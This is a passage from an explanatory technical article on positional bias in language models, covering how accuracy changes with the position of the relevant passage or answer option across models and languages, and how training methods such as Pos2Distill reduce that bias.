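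| Language | Llama, first | Llama, middle | Llama, last | Qwen, first | Qwen, middle | Qwen, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 94.6% | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Russian | 90.6% | 88.8% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| German | 71.9% | 66.8% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| Hindi | 72.9% | 67.6% | 64.4% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| Vietnamese | 73.7% | 70.7% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% |

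Llama clearly favoured the beginning, doing best with the relevant passage first in every language. Qwen showed only a slight preference for late positions in these prompts, although Menschikov and colleagues describe it as favouring them. It did best with the passage last in three languages, and its scores for the first and last positions never differed by more than 2.4 points.

A mask and RoPE therefore don't determine the pattern on their own. Training is a natural explanation for the difference, but the two models also differ in number of layers and other design details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

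Llama's bias also varies by language, with a gap between the first and last positions of 2.1 points in English and 8.5 in Hindi, but the difficulty of the questions may matter more than the language. The English and Russian questions come from different collections than the others. In German, Hindi and Vietnamese, which share a collection, the gaps are 7.3, 8.5 and 8.1 points.

Li and colleagues tested models on translations of the same multiple-choice exam questions. When they moved the correct option from A to D and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B varied by 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. GPT-5.2 varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Each model's architecture and weights were the same in every language, so a fixed architectural bias can't explain these differences alone. It could still contribute, because a small bias towards one position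 changes more answers when a model is less sure of them.

The examples in a prompt can change the bias. Qwen3-1.7B varied by 15.3 points when it had to answer immediately without examples, and by 56.9 points after five examples that gave answers without reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same change raised the variation from 1.6 to 10.1 points. With five examples that showed the reasoning, the variation was 5.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues point out that the correct options in a prompt's examples may be unevenly distributed over the letters. If so, a model can pick up a positional preference from the prompt, with no change to its weights.

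### Teaching a model with its own best answers

If the architecture fully determined the bias, further training could not remove it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested this with Pos2Distill, a method in which a model learns from the answers it gives when the passage containing the answer comes first.

In the bridge example, the original model might give "Ada" a probability of 0.8 with passage 3 at the front and 0.3 with it in the middle. Training pushes the second probability towards the first. For each token of the answer, the method minimises

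loss for place k = KL(original model, gold passage first ‖ trained model, gold passage in place k)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The method gives extra weight to places where the match is poor. A further term keeps the model from getting worse when the gold passage really is first.

The researchers added these parts one at a time for Qwen1.5-7B, using 20 passages and questions from Google's Natural Questions. The columns give accuracy by position of the gold passage:

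| Training | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Copy the text of the answers | 61.7% | 58.7% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Match the probabilities | 61.7% | 64.3% | 65.6% | 66.4% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| Also weight difficult places | 64.5% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Also protect the first place | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

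Copying the answers made accuracy almost even, but mainly by lowering it for the first position. As with parallel context windows, evenness alone is a poor measure of success. Matching the probabilities raised average accuracy and reversed the bias. The model did 12.7 points better with the gold passage first than last before training, but 5.9 points better with that passage last afterwards. The mask and RoPE were the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the weights can determine which end a model favours.

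The full method reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from 16.7 to 2.6 points for Qwen1.5-7B and from 11.8 to 2.8 for Mistral-7B. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the gap with 30 passages fell from 7.0 to 3.8 points. Training on 250 examples raised Mistral's average accuracy from 64.8% to 70.2%, which was most of the gain it made with the full training set. Mistral was trained on prompts with 20 passages, but its gap also fell on prompts with 50, from 17.8 to 3.0 points.

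Training also changed the models' attention. When the gold passage moved from position 1 to 20, the trained model's attention moved with it. This fits the idea that uneven attention causes uneven accuracy, but the training could have changed other things too.

For questions that require two passages, Wang, Xiong and colleagues expected models to reason best when both passages were at the end of the prompt, next to each other and in logical order. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% with the passages arranged this way and 26.8% in the worst arrangement, where other passages separated the two. After learning from its own reasoning in the favorable arrangement, it scored between 46.5% and 51.3% in all the arrangements tested.

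Training can change positional bias without targeting it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts. At first, in prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had the most trouble predicting an answer when the relevant sentence was between 30% and 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank considerably as training went on. The result fits the speculation by Veseli and colleagues that the weakness comes from training on short sequences.

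These successes don't show that the original training created the bias. Suppose the architecture gives passage 1 an advantage of one point in a head's attention scores, and fine-tuning teaches the head to subtract one point there. Accuracy would become even, just as it would if fine-tuning had removed a bias learned in earlier training. Likewise, PINE's results don't show that the architecture created the bias, because changing the mask and the position numbers would remove a learned preference as well as a built-in one. Separating the two causes would require training a language model twice from scratch, once on ordinary text and once on text that differs only in where the useful information appears. The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Salvatore and colleagues come closest, but they use lists of items instead of ordinary text.
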